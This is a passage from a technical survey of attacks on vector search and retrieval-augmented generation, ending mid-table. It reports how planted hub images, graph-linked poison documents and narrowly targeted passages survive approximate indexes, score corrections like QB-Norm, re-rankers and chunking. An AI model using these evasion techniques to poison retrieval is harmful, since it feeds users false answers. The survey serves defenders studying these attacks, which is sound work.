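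The rates for targeted captions are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have tested these hubs on the captions used to build them. In a further experiment without this problem, they built hubs from captions in other data sets and tested them on MS COCO.

| Source of captions | Universal hub first | Word hub first | Cluster hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos (MSR-VTT) | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
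| Sounds (AudioCaps) | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

Universal hubs lost much of their strength when the attacker's captions differed from those of real users, but cluster hubs mostly kept theirs. The cluster hubs had some advantage, because the MS COCO captions were used to define the clusters. Keeping query logs secret therefore protects an operator more against universal hubs than against cluster hubs.

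### Attackers without the model

To test whether hubs transfer between models, Zhang and colleagues optimised an image against three of their four models and tried it on the fourth. They also tested an attack in which the attacker can only send images to the target model and see the resulting vectors, making up to 100,000 requests per image.

| Target model | Transfer: first | Transfer: top ten | Requests only: first | Requests only: top ten |
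|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 23.4% |

Transfer worked between ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT because ImageBind uses the same core image encoder, but it failed almost completely for the other two models. Shereen and colleagues likewise found that altered pages never ranked first when the target model was not among those used to make them. But many products build on a few public encoders, so a system can be vulnerable even if its exact model is private.

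Zhang and colleagues checked this with an example image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses its own variant of CLIP, whereas the researchers optimised their images against OpenCLIP-ViT. In the bird collection, an altered image came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%, compared with about 2.5% expected for a random image. The test shows that images optimised against one model can also work on a complete application that uses another, but it covers only image queries and a collection of 200 pictures.

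### Processing images before indexing

An operator can compress, blur or slightly distort every image before embedding it, to try to destroy the attacker's fine adjustments. Zhang and colleagues considered JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips and small geometric distortions. Even without an attack, these transformations lowered the share of captions whose top result was the correct image by an average of 14.1% across the models.

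An attacker can also optimise an image to work after such processing. With ImageBind, images made this way still came first for 24.6% of captions, down from 85.1%. That is about 6,150 captions, or 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub. The researchers don't report results for each kind of processing separately, so light compression alone might offer a better balance between protection and search quality. Rephrasing the queries did not help in Shereen and colleagues' test, where the altered page still came first for at least 93% of queries with CLIP-L.

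Processing also can't remove a false message that is plainly visible. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change a detail in a relevant photograph, such as the number of toes on a rooster, so that it supported a wrong answer. They didn't need access to the search system to do this. They added the edited photograph to a collection of 30,000 images. When the system compared the question directly with images, the edited photograph came first for 67% to 88% of target questions. When the system wrote a caption for each image and searched the captions instead, it came first for 57% to 88%.

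Replacing image vectors with caption vectors therefore doesn't solve the problem, although it should make invisible pixel changes harder to exploit. The collections consisted of everyday photographs and probably contained few good answers to the specialised questions, which may have made it easier for the edited images to rank highly. TruFor, a detector for forged images, blocked only 3.89% of a sample of 180.

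## Checking what the approximate index changes

The calculations so far assume that the system compares each query with every stored vector, which takes too long in a large collection. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that searching 500,000 documents took 70.5 milliseconds per query with exact search and 0.7 milliseconds with an approximate index. The approximate index can miss documents that belong in the top-k, so it might miss planted documents too.

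### Searching a graph

Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) is one of the most widely used indexes. *Three Algorithms for Merging Hierarchical Navigable Small World Graphs* (2025) lists PostgreSQL's vector extension, Oracle, Milvus and Weaviate among the databases that offer it. HNSW is a layered graph that links each document to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every document, and each layer above it contains a smaller subset.

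A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to the linked document most similar to the query. When no linked document is more similar than the current one, it drops to the next layer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the most similar documents found so far and follows their links until it has explored every document on the list.

Suppose that the upper layer contains only A and D, linked to each other, and the bottom layer contains ten documents:

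| Document | Cosine to the query | Links in the bottom layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | B, C |
| B | 0.35 | A, D, I |
| C | 0.30 | A, D, J |
| D | 0.50 | B, C, E, F |
| E | 0.65 | D, G |
| F | 0.60 | D, H |
| G | 0.55 | E |
| H | 0.80 | F |
| I | 0.10 | B |
| J | 0.15 | C |

The search starts at A, moves to D and drops to the bottom layer, where it compares the query with B, C, E and F. If the list has room for one document, the search keeps E. E's only new link leads to G, which is less similar to the query, so the search returns E and misses H. If the list has room for two, the search keeps E and F, and finds H through F. Neither search looks at I or J. In a collection of millions, a search leaves almost all the documents unchecked.

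Suppose that someone plants a document P with a cosine of 0.98 to the query. To add P, the index searches for P's nearest neighbours much as it would for a query's, and links P to some of them. Because P's vector is almost the same as the query's, its neighbours are probably H and E. If the index links P to both, even the short search that missed H finds P, by going from D to E to P.

### Cells and compressed vectors

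Another kind of index clusters the vectors into cells, storing each vector with its nearest cluster centre. It compares a query with the centres and searches only the closest few cells. With a million vectors in 1,000 equal cells, searching ten cells takes 1,000 comparisons with centres and 10,000 with documents, about 1% of the work of an exact search. The search can miss a good match just inside a cell it skips, but a document planted very close to the query is usually in the same cell as the query.

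Product quantisation compresses each vector by cutting it into pieces and replacing each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a table of typical pieces. A vector of 768 numbers normally takes 3,072 bytes. With 64 pieces and 256 typical entries for each, it takes 64 bytes. Scores computed from the compressed vectors are estimates, so documents with similar scores can swap places in the ranking. Systems often combine compression with cells.

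### Measuring an index's recall

The recall of an index is the share of the exact top-k that it returns, averaged over a set of queries $Q$. If $E_k(q)$ is the exact top-k for a query and $A_k(q)$ is the approximate one,

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{|A_k(q) \cap E_k(q)|}{k}$$

If an approximate index returns nine of the top ten results from exact search for a query, its recall for that query is 0.9. Recall measures agreement with exact search, not relevance, so if planted documents fill the exact top ten, an index with perfect recall returns all of them.

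### Whether approximation protects

An index is most likely to lose documents near the entry score. If the entry score is 0.68, an error of just over 0.01 would push out a document at 0.69, but a document at 0.98 would need an error of 0.30. Graph search doesn't make these scoring errors, but it also tends to find a document much closer to the query than its competitors, as in the example.

Pathak and Sharma repeated their test with ten vectors at a cosine of about 0.98 on a live HNSW index. The vectors held 9.9 of the top ten places on average, compared with 9.96 under exact search, so the attacker lost less than 1% of the places to approximation. Their earlier test, in which ordinary sentences filled all ten places, also used an HNSW index.

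Those attacks each targeted a single query. Li and colleagues instead placed vectors at the centres of document clusters to reach queries of every kind. They compared four types of index using three embedding models and three collections. The table shows the average of the nine results for each index.

| Index | Top ten places held by planted vectors | Cases with more places than exact search |
|---|---|---|
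| Exact search | 54.5% | n/a |
| HNSW | 57.1% | 9 of 9 |
| Cells | 56.2% | 9 of 9 |
| Cells with compression | 53.3% | 4 of 9 |

Planted vectors did slightly better with HNSW and cell indexes than with exact search. A likely reason is that these indexes missed genuine documents more often than planted ones, so the planted ones moved up in the ranking. Changing the indexes' settings made only a moderate difference. Very strong compression reduced the planted vectors' share from about 77% to 50% in one collection, but it also made ordinary search less accurate.

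Chen and colleagues found that HNSW gave more protection against an older attack that tries to rank for a whole topic. For the queries the attack used to create its documents, the appearance rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with HNSW than with exact search in a collection of 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower in a collection of a million. This fits the argument about entry scores, because a few dozen documents that must cover a whole topic usually have smaller margins than documents aimed at one query. Li and colleagues inserted far more vectors, equal to 1% of the collection, which may explain why approximation didn't weaken their attack.

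The size of the collection can matter more than the index. With 40 planted documents and HNSW, the same topic attack reached 93.7% of unseen queries in a collection of 10,000 documents but only 9.2% in one of 500,000. Testing on a small sample of a collection can greatly overstate the danger.

An attacker can also design documents to suit the graph. Chen and colleagues made planted documents similar enough to one another that the index linked them, so a search that found one could continue to the others. In a collection of two million documents, with a search list of 16, 40 planted documents reached 65.9% of unseen queries, compared with 56.3% for a set without the documents designed to connect the others. Under exact search, the two sets differed by less than one percentage point.

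Shortening the search list is a poor defence. With 60 planted documents, reducing it from 256 to 16 lowered the appearance rate only from 74.1% to 68.5%. A shorter list also makes the search more likely to miss genuine documents.

### Making an index slow or inaccurate

An attacker might also try to slow the index or make it miss documents that exact search would return. Most of the relevant research is theoretical and concerns how badly an index can perform on the worst possible data.

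Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, studied three graph indexes: HNSW, NSG and DiskANN. They proved a guarantee only for a slow version of DiskANN, which considers every other document when it chooses a document's links. In the resulting graph, each document either links to any given target or links to a document at least $\alpha$ times closer to that target, where $\alpha$ is typically 2.

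Suppose that the nearest document is at distance $D$ from the query and the search has reached a document at distance $x$. The distance between these two documents is at most $x + D$, so some link leads to a document within $(x + D)/\alpha$ of the nearest one. The distance from the query to the next document is therefore at most

$$\frac{x + D}{\alpha} + D$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $D = 1$, this limit falls from 11 to 7, 5 and then 4, and approaches 3, so the search quickly finds a document at most about three times as far away as the nearest one.

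This is a weak guarantee for text embeddings. If the nearest document has a cosine of 0.9 to the query, a document three times as far away has a cosine of only 0.1. The proof is also useful only when the data effectively have few dimensions. Building the graph took several hundred hours for collections of more than 100,000 points.

Indyk and Xu constructed data sets that make searches slow in HNSW, NSG and the faster version of DiskANN. The search has to work through a large group of points near the query, none of which links directly to the answer. In collections of 100,000 to two million points, the indexes generally had to examine about 10% of the points before they found good neighbours. These measurements come from artificial two-dimensional data and do not prove how the indexes behave on embeddings.

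*On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026) proved a broader limit. For any standard graph index, including HNSW, there are collections in which search time grows in proportion to the number of documents, even when the query is identical to a stored vector. In their example, all the vectors are at right angles to each other and have different lengths, so the shortest is the closest to every other vector, followed by the second shortest, and so on. The search follows the same path for every query until it reaches the target.

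A small change extends the proof to cosine similarity. But the example needs as many dimensions as documents, and the largest embeddings have about 4,096 dimensions. So the example doesn't show that an attacker could slow down searches of a real collection of millions of documents this way.

Locality-sensitive hashing, an older method, sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors are likely to share one. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, studied a version for vectors of zeros and ones, where the distance is the number of positions that differ. They proved that someone who adapts each query to the previous answers can find a query that is close to a stored vector but makes the index return nothing. If the index fails with probability $\delta$, random guessing takes about $1/\delta$ queries to find a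 failure, while the number of queries their method needs grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the stored vectors and that no other stored vector is near the target. On most of the data sets tested, the method reliably caused failures only at distances well beyond those the index's guarantee covers. The attack works through queries, so it doesn't hide a document from other people's searches. It could matter more where the search is a safety check, such as one for near copies of banned documents.

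A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that inserted vectors to slow down an embedding index or lower its recall. The closest result is a side effect in Chen and colleagues' test. With 60 planted documents and a search list of 16, a search that reached one planted document visited 34 others on average, taking time it could have spent on genuine documents.

### Hubs as shortcuts

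Natural hubs can help a graph index find other documents, though an operator may want to delete them because they match too many queries. *Down with the Hierarchy* compared HNSW with a version with only the bottom layer, using 13 data sets of up to 100 million vectors. On high-dimensional data, the two were about equally fast and accurate. The proposed explanation is that hubs already provide the shortcuts between distant parts of the graph that the upper layers are meant to add.

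In that study, a hub is one of the 1% or 5% of documents that searches visit most often, whether or not it appears in the results. Hubs tended to link to one another, and searches visited them mostly in the first 5% to 10% of their steps. With random data, the effect was strong for Euclidean distance but much weaker for cosine similarity. Random data have no central direction, however, so the effect could be stronger for anisotropic embeddings. In GloVe, a set of real word vectors compared by angle, hubs were strongly linked to one another, although searches spent less time in hubs than they did in some Euclidean data sets.

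Deleting many natural hubs might therefore slow searches down or lower recall. This is an inference from how searches use hubs, not a measured effect. An operator could avoid the risk by keeping a hub in the graph but excluding it from the results. Daliri and colleagues tested a similar idea to speed up search, adding cluster centres that a search could pass through but never return. In one collection of word vectors, adding centres equal to 5% of the collection reduced comparisons by about 25% at the same recall for the nearest neighbour.

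### Comparing exact and approximate results

To check whether an index offers any protection, an operator can add planted documents to a full-size copy of the collection and run the same queries through exact search and the normal index. At 70 milliseconds per exact search, 200 queries take about 14 seconds. The operator then calculates recall separately for planted and genuine documents, as in this invented example:

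| Documents | In the exact top ten | Also returned by the index | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Genuine | 1,400 | 1,302 | 93% |

The index loses genuine documents more often than planted ones, which the overall recall of 94.8% doesn't show. It also fills the 104 missing places with documents from outside the exact top ten, so the operator should count any planted documents among these replacements.

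If recall is clearly lower for planted documents, the index reduces exposure to that attack. The operator should still use the exact results as the main estimate, because new settings or a better attack could remove the protection.

The operator can check for disruption by running ordinary queries before and after adding the planted documents, recalculating the exact results each time, and comparing recall and response times. Repeating the test on several rebuilt indexes helps because HNSW makes random choices during construction, so a single graph may perform unusually well or badly.

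## Correcting scores for documents that match too many queries

A hub scores well for many unrelated queries, while the right document usually scores well for only a few. Hubness correction therefore lowers a document's score for a query if the document is also close to many other queries. An operator can apply it when ranking results, without changing the embedding model or index.

Researchers developed several such corrections for natural hubs. Local scaling compares the distance between two items with the distance from each to its own nearest neighbours. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) doubles the similarity between a query and a document, then subtracts the query's average similarity to its closest documents and the document's average similarity to its closest queries. The inverted softmax exponentiates a document's score for the query, then divides it by the sum of the document's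 exponentiated scores for many queries.

### Query-bank normalisation

Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, built on the inverted softmax. Their method, QB-Norm, compares each document with a query bank, a stored sample of typical queries $b_1, \dots, b_N$. If $s(q,d)$ is the original similarity between query and document, the corrected score is

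$$\hat{s}(q,d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\beta s(q,d)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta s(b_i,d)}} & \text{if } d^*(q) \in A \\[2ex] s(q,d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d^*(q)$ is the document with the highest original score for query $q$. The activation set $A$ contains every document that ranks first for at least one bank query. For a given query, the system corrects either every document's score or none.

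The temperature factor $\beta$ sets how much more a high score counts than a low one. Bogolin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 20 in nearly all their tests. At that setting, a score counts about seven times as much as one that is 0.1 lower.

Suppose the bank has ten queries and $\beta$ is 20. A hub scores the same for the user's query as for every bank query, and the right document matches only one bank query.

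| Document | Score for the query | Scores for the bank queries | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.39 | 0.39 for all ten | 0.10 |
| Right document | 0.31 | 0.31 for one, 0.10 for nine | 0.88 |

The hub ranks first for bank queries, so it is in the activation set and the correction applies. Its corrected score is $e^{7.8}/(10\,e^{7.8})$, or 0.10. The right document's score is $e^{6.2}/(e^{6.2} + 9e^{2})$, or about 0.88, so it moves into first place.

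### A hub that the bank misses

Now suppose the hub targets a topic that none of the bank queries covers. It still scores 0.39 for the user's query, but only 0.10 for each bank query, so it never ranks first for any of them and is left out of the activation set. Because the document with the highest original score for the user's query is outside that set, the system doesn't change the ranking, and the hub ranks first by 0.39 to 0.31.

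Removing the activation rule would not help, because the hub's corrected score would be $e^{7.8}/(10\,e^{2})$, or 33, compared with 0.88 for the right document. The formula gives higher scores to documents that are unlike the bank, whether or not they are relevant.

This is also why a badly chosen bank can harm ordinary search. In a video search test by Bogolin and colleagues, the correct video ranked first for 14.9% of queries before correction. The inverted softmax raised this to 17.1% with a bank of similar queries, but lowered it to 11.6% with a bank of film descriptions. With the activation rule, the rate stayed at 14.9% even when the bank held film descriptions. The rule protects ordinary search from a poor bank, but it also lets through any hub that the bank misses.

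The correction can even promote a planted document. Suppose the right document ranks first with a score of 0.31 and is in the activation set, while a planted document scores 0.25 for the query and 0.10 for every bank query. After correction, the planted document scores 2.0 and overtakes the right document, which scores 0.88.

### Planted hubs under QB-Norm

Zhang and colleagues tested QB-Norm against the altered images described earlier, using ImageBind and the MS COCO captions. They recalculated the correction after adding each image, which makes the defence as strong as possible.

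| Hub | Queries | First: uncorrected | First: corrected | Top ten: uncorrected | Top ten: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based | Targeted | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster-based | Targeted | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | All | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

QB-Norm worked very well against universal hubs. With such a hub in the collection, the correct image came first for 10.9% of captions without the correction and 49.7% with it. Uncorrected search scored slightly lower, 48.4%, even when no hub had been planted, probably because the correction also demotes natural hubs.

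After correction, universal hubs still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, probably because of the activation rule. If the first-place image was outside the activation set, the original ranking did not change, so a hub lower in the top ten stayed there. Before correction, hubs were in the top ten but not first for 13.9% of captions.

Hubs aimed at one topic kept most of their success against the defence, even though Zhang and colleagues had made them without taking it into account. The researchers explain that the bank represents typical queries, while the attack targets a small, unusual subset of queries.

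The activation rule can't fully explain why cluster hubs survive correction. Without correction, they came first for 8.6% of all captions, so a bank of typical captions would almost certainly put them in the activation set. The correction removed nearly all their first places for unrelated captions but was too weak to do so for the targeted ones.

As a larger example, suppose the bank has 5,000 queries. The right document scores 0.31 for the user's query and one bank query, and 0.10 for the others. A topic hub scores 0.39 for the user's query and for the bank queries on its topic, and 0.10 for the others. The right document overtakes the hub only if at least 62 bank queries, or 1.2% of the bank, are on the hub's topic. An average cluster in the MS COCO test contained 0.1% of the captions, which would be five queries in this bank.

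### A faster correction

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, proposed a simpler correction that uses only the k bank queries closest to each document:

$$\hat{s}(q,d) = s(q,d) - \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(b_j,d)$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula ranks documents in the same order as CSLS, because the other term in CSLS is the same for every document.

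The method also works with an ordinary vector index. The system appends the penalty to the document's vector and −1 to the query's, so the dot product subtracts the penalty. Using an index both to find the closest bank queries and to run the search made the method over 100 times faster than exhaustive search and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. For CLIP on MS COCO, the method reduced the number of captions matched to the strongest natural hub from 162 to 48.

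The formula was less effective against planted hubs. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, universal hubs came first for 3.3% of captions and reached the top ten for 45.2%, compared with 0% and 12.2% under QB-Norm. They attribute the gap to differences between the few bank queries used for each document and the queries the attack targets. The formula also leaves out any matches beyond those few bank queries, so a hub with thousands of matches may get much the same correction as an image with a few dozen.

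This correction might do better against topic hubs, because the bank queries closest to such a hub should be about its topic. Zhang and colleagues report results only for universal hubs, so this remains untested.

### A larger or more specific bank

Adding more queries to the bank hardly helps if the mix stays the same, because the hub's topic still makes up the same share. In the example with 5,000 queries, a bank ten times as large would contain about 50 queries on the topic instead of five, but the sum for the right document would also grow tenfold, so the hub would keep its lead.

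An operator can instead give a sensitive topic more queries than its normal share, but can't do this for every topic. If each topic needs 1.2% of the bank, there is room for only about 80 topics, whereas Zhang and colleagues divided their captions into 1,000 clusters. This approach therefore suits an operator who knows which topics an attacker is likely to choose, such as the company's own products.

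A separate bank of queries for each topic would avoid that limit. The system would identify the topic of a query and correct the scores using only the bank for that topic. A hub covering the whole topic would then match most of the bank and lose rank. There appears to be no published test of this approach against planted hubs. An attacker could also respond by targeting a narrower set of queries.

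In the extreme case, the attacker targets a single query. A document that copies the query's wording matches that query and a few others, as the genuine answer does. Counting how many queries each document matches therefore can't distinguish the attacker's document from the genuine answer, however large or specific the query bank is.

### Where the bank queries come from

The search log is usually the best source of bank queries, but it can contain names, health questions and company secrets. Storing only the queries' embeddings does not fully protect this information. Li and colleagues describe embedding inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the original text from its vector.

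Public queries avoid this privacy risk but may be less like the queries the system receives. Without correction, CLIP ranked the correct image first for 30.4% of captions in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests on MS COCO. Correction raised this to 37.5% with a bank of MS COCO captions, but only to 33.5% with captions from another photo collection, Flickr30k.

If the bank is drawn from recent searches, attackers can also manipulate the ranking by submitting many queries that resemble a competitor's document, so that the system wrongly treats the document as a hub. In the example with ten bank queries, adding one more query for which the right document scores 0.31 would reduce its corrected score from 0.88 to 0.47. A single query would have much less effect in a large bank, and removing repeated queries from the same user would make the attack harder.

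### Cost and delay between updates

Every new document needs its own correction and may also change the activation set. Zhang and colleagues call a system diligent if it updates both after every addition, and lazy if it updates them periodically. In a lazy system, a newly planted hub is outside the activation set and keeps its full advantage until the next update, which could be almost a day away if updates run nightly. All their results are for the diligent version, which they think requires too much computation for real systems because a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries.

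The cost at search time can be small. Taking the logarithm of the corrected score and dividing by $\beta$ preserves the order of the documents and gives

$$s(q,d) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta s(b_i,d)}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the user's query, so the system can calculate it once per document and store that single number instead of every score between the document and the bank. *NeighborRetr* (2025), which presents a method for reducing hubs during training, reports that its search ran 300 times faster than QB-Norm with a bank of 10,000 queries. Storing one number per document would probably remove much of that difference.

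Updating is also fast for a bank of a few thousand queries. Pathak and Sharma built a screening system that does a very similar calculation for each new document. Comparing the document with 5,571 sample queries and updating their entry scores took 0.9 milliseconds, while embedding the document took 26.4 milliseconds. The update time did not depend on the size of the collection, but it grows with the number of queries, so a million queries would take about 160 milliseconds per document, six times as long as the embedding.

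An operator with a moderate-sized query bank can therefore calculate each new document's correction before making the document searchable, so that none goes uncorrected between updates. A bank large enough to cover many narrow topics would require much more computation.

### Documents that are rightly popular

Some documents match many queries because they answer them, and the correction can rank these below less relevant documents. Suppose five of the ten bank queries are about returns. A shop's returns page scores 0.39 for those five and for a customer's question about returns, and 0.10 for the other five bank queries. Its corrected score is 0.20. A less relevant page that scores 0.31 for the question and for one bank query, and 0.10 for the other nine, gets 0.88 and ranks first.

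The benchmarks that show better accuracy after correction hardly test whether it wrongly lowers the rank of documents that are the right answer to many queries. In MS COCO, each image has five captions, so no image is the right answer to hundreds of queries. A company help centre may have several pages that each correctly answer hundreds of queries, and its operator should check their rankings separately instead of relying on average accuracy.

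Counting matches isn't enough to resolve this, since Pathak and Sharma's threshold flagged most natural hubs along with the planted ones. Habler and colleagues suggest lowering the scores only of documents that a detector has flagged, which would leave most of the ranking unchanged. A popular page would still be penalised if the detector mistook it for a planted one, so an operator would need to review flagged documents or exempt pages known to be legitimate.

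### Other corrections tested against planted hubs

*Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2022) describes an early test of hubness correction as a defence. The attacks altered songs so that a recommender would suggest them more often. The recommender held 5,000 songs and recommended the five nearest neighbours of each. An attack succeeded if the altered song appeared in at least 25 of these lists.

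The defence, Mutual Proximity, replaces the distance between songs $x$ and $y$ with the share of all songs that are farther from $x$ than $y$ is and farther from $y$ than $x$ is. The share is high when each song is among the other's nearest neighbours. A hub is close to many songs, so its share with most of them is low.

Mutual Proximity reduced the attack's success rate from 44.1% to between 0.4% and 5.7%, even though the attacks took the defence into account. The most successful of these attacks also added clearly more noise to the songs. Ordinary recommendations improved too, as the share of songs the system never recommended fell from 33.3% to 8.2%.

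The recommender used hand-designed sound features instead of a neural embedding model, so the result may not apply to modern search. The threshold of 25 lists also measures only broad success, so a song that dominated 20 lists in one narrow style would count as a failed attack. Calculating Mutual Proximity exactly takes time proportional to the square of the collection's size, although faster approximations exist.

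In the most recent test, Li and colleagues planted vectors at the centres of document clusters and tried three corrections, using Contriever and exact search. Z-score normalisation standardises the numbers in each vector, centred normalisation is the mean removal discussed earlier, and noHub rearranges the vectors to spread them over a sphere. The table shows the share of the top ten places that the planted vectors held.

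| Collection | No correction | Z-score | Centred | noHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 83.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 65.4% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 68.7% | 10.0% | 47.3% |

Z-score normalisation made the attack more successful in all three collections. Centred normalisation and noHub mostly made it less successful, but they also changed ordinary results. Recall at ten was 86% to 90% with z-score normalisation, 59% to 77% with centred normalisation and 5% to 11% with noHub, which makes noHub unusable for search.

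These recall figures probably measure how much of the original top ten remains, since Contriever finds relevant MS MARCO passages much less reliably than 90% recall would imply. If so, a figure of 59% means that centred normalisation replaced about four of the ten results. An operator would need relevance judgements to tell whether the replacements were worse.

Centred normalisation changed both the planted vectors' success and the genuine results more than the earlier rough estimate suggested. That estimate assumed that queries and documents have the same average vector, which is often untrue and may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues also placed their vectors using the original embeddings. An attacker who knew about the correction could calculate the cluster centres after removing the mean, but Li and colleagues do not report testing this.

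Other recent work focuses on natural hubs. *MINER* (2026) uses CSLS to help find rare objects in images, partly because it has no temperature factor to tune. *NeighborRetr* reduces hubs while training the model, so it needs no query bank, and applying QB-Norm afterwards worsened its results. *Balance Act* (2023) uses a bank of sample documents alongside the bank of queries. No correction method introduced in 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published test against hubs planted for a single topic, the kind that QB-Norm failed to stop.

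## Adding a re-ranker or keyword search

Score correction can't stop a document planted for a single query, because such a document doesn't match unusually many queries. A re-ranker scores each candidate again by processing it together with the query. Keyword search adds a second ranking based on matching words. With either one, a document may need more than high vector similarity to reach the user.

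### How a cross-encoder reads a passage

Most re-rankers are cross-encoders. A retriever computes a passage's vector before any query arrives, so one vector has to serve every question the passage might answer. A cross-encoder joins the query and the passage into one text and gives the pair a single score:

$$s_{\text{retriever}}(q,d) = E(q) \cdot E(d), \qquad s_{\text{cross-encoder}}(q,d) = F([q;d])$$

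$E$ is the embedding model, $F$ is the cross-encoder and $[q;d]$ is the query and passage joined into one text. Inside $F$, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so the words of the query and the passage influence each other. For the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", $F$ can connect "sister city" with "twinned with" in the passage, and its score can reflect whether the passage says this about Leonessa or another town.

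The system can't calculate a re-ranker's scores in advance, because each one depends on the query. Scoring a million passages would mean running the re-ranker a million times per query, so systems use it only on the retriever's candidates. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports that a re-ranker with 22 million parameters added 120 milliseconds per query, and one with 220 million added 340 milliseconds.

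Operators often train a re-ranker further on their own data. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 questions in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. For each question, the training target was 1 for passages that answered it and 0 for ten irrelevant passages that the retriever had returned. The re-ranker therefore learned from many passages that were close to the query but didn't answer it. Much planted text is also like this, although the training data contained no planted text.

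Text optimised against one embedding model usually works less well on another, though the size of the drop varies. HotFlip passages rarely transferred in the tests described earlier. But fluent documents that Qian optimised against Contriever reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of queries on five other retrievers, compared with 84.6% on Contriever itself. A cross-encoder is also trained for a different task, so it is less likely to score the same tokens highly. Yang and colleagues add that attention lets it detect the mismatch between a pasted-in query and the surrounding text, but they infer this from how the model works and did not test it separately.

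### What a re-ranker cannot fix

A re-ranker can only reorder the candidates it receives. In Pathak and Sharma's test, ten planted documents filled all of a query's top ten places, so a re-ranker given only those ten would have had no genuine document to promote.

A larger pool of candidates brings in more genuine passages, but it takes longer to re-rank and also admits planted documents that narrowly missed a smaller pool, as many of Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic passages did. Yang and colleagues tested a larger pool against P3A, an attack they designed to survive re-ranking. Increasing the pool from 40 to 100 candidates lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 76.0% to 72.2%. For a version made without access to the re-ranker, the rate fell from 76.4% to 63.0%.

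Re-rankers can also score a false passage highly, because their training labels record relevance, not truth. If a user asks for Leonessa's sister city, a passage naming Avignon answers the question as directly as one naming Gonesse, the correct answer, so the re-ranker has no basis for ranking the correct passage higher.

A re-ranker can even help a planted passage. Yang and colleagues planted false passages written by a language model, with nothing added to help the retriever find them. On MS MARCO, the attacker's answer appeared in 13.8% of responses without a re-ranker and in 25.2% with one. The planted share of the five passages given to the answering model rose from 13% to 22%. The retriever had probably placed many of them in the top 100 but outside the top five, and the re-ranker moved them up because they answered the question. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the re-ranker made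 these passages less successful.

### Chunking and re-ranking together

In the comparison by Nie and colleagues described earlier, adding both chunking and re-ranking cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88.2% to 13.3%, but an attack built for the whole pipeline still succeeded about 92% of the time. The success rate of Joint-GCG, which optimises text for the retriever and the answering model together, fell from 94.3% to 32.2% in the same test, with GPT-4o and Natural Questions. Without any attack, accuracy hardly changed, from 46.2% to 45.1%.

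Chunking alone can make a planted document ineffective, so not every failed attack can be credited to re-ranking. For example, if a document is a copied question followed by a false answer, the system might split it between the two. The chunk that matches the query would then contain only the question, and the false answer would be in a separate chunk without the matching wording.

Nie and colleagues measured this damage by dividing the query similarity of a document's best chunk by that of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.30 for Joint-GCG. With 512 characters, it was about 0.7 for both. Re-rankers reliably selected a chunk only if its ratio was at least 0.7, and no document from either attack reached that level with the smallest chunks.

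Chunk size also affected the attack built for the whole pipeline, though much less. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 80% to 85% of the time with 128-character chunks and about 90% with 512-character chunks. Late chunking, which embeds the whole document before splitting it, lowered the rate for the smallest chunks to between 70% and 74%. Very small chunks may also separate genuine answers from the context that explains them, so an operator should measure search quality before choosing them.

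The high starting success rates may overstate the attacks' effect. In the system with only a retriever, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 88.2% and the rate of correct answers was 32.6%. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the responses counted as both, and a response that mentions both answers may not have misled anyone.

### Counting what survives

Yang and colleagues tested re-ranking without adding chunking. They planted five passages for each of 500 questions, retrieved 100 candidates and used the re-ranker to select five to give to Llama 3. They also appended the question to every candidate before re-ranking, so that planted passages gained no advantage from already containing a copy of the question. The table shows the results on Natural Questions with MiniLM as the re-ranker. This MiniLM is a cross-encoder, not the small embedding model of the same name discussed earlier.

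| Planted text | Attacker's answer: no re-ranker | Attacker's answer: re-ranker | Share of the five passages: no re-ranker | Share of the five passages: re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
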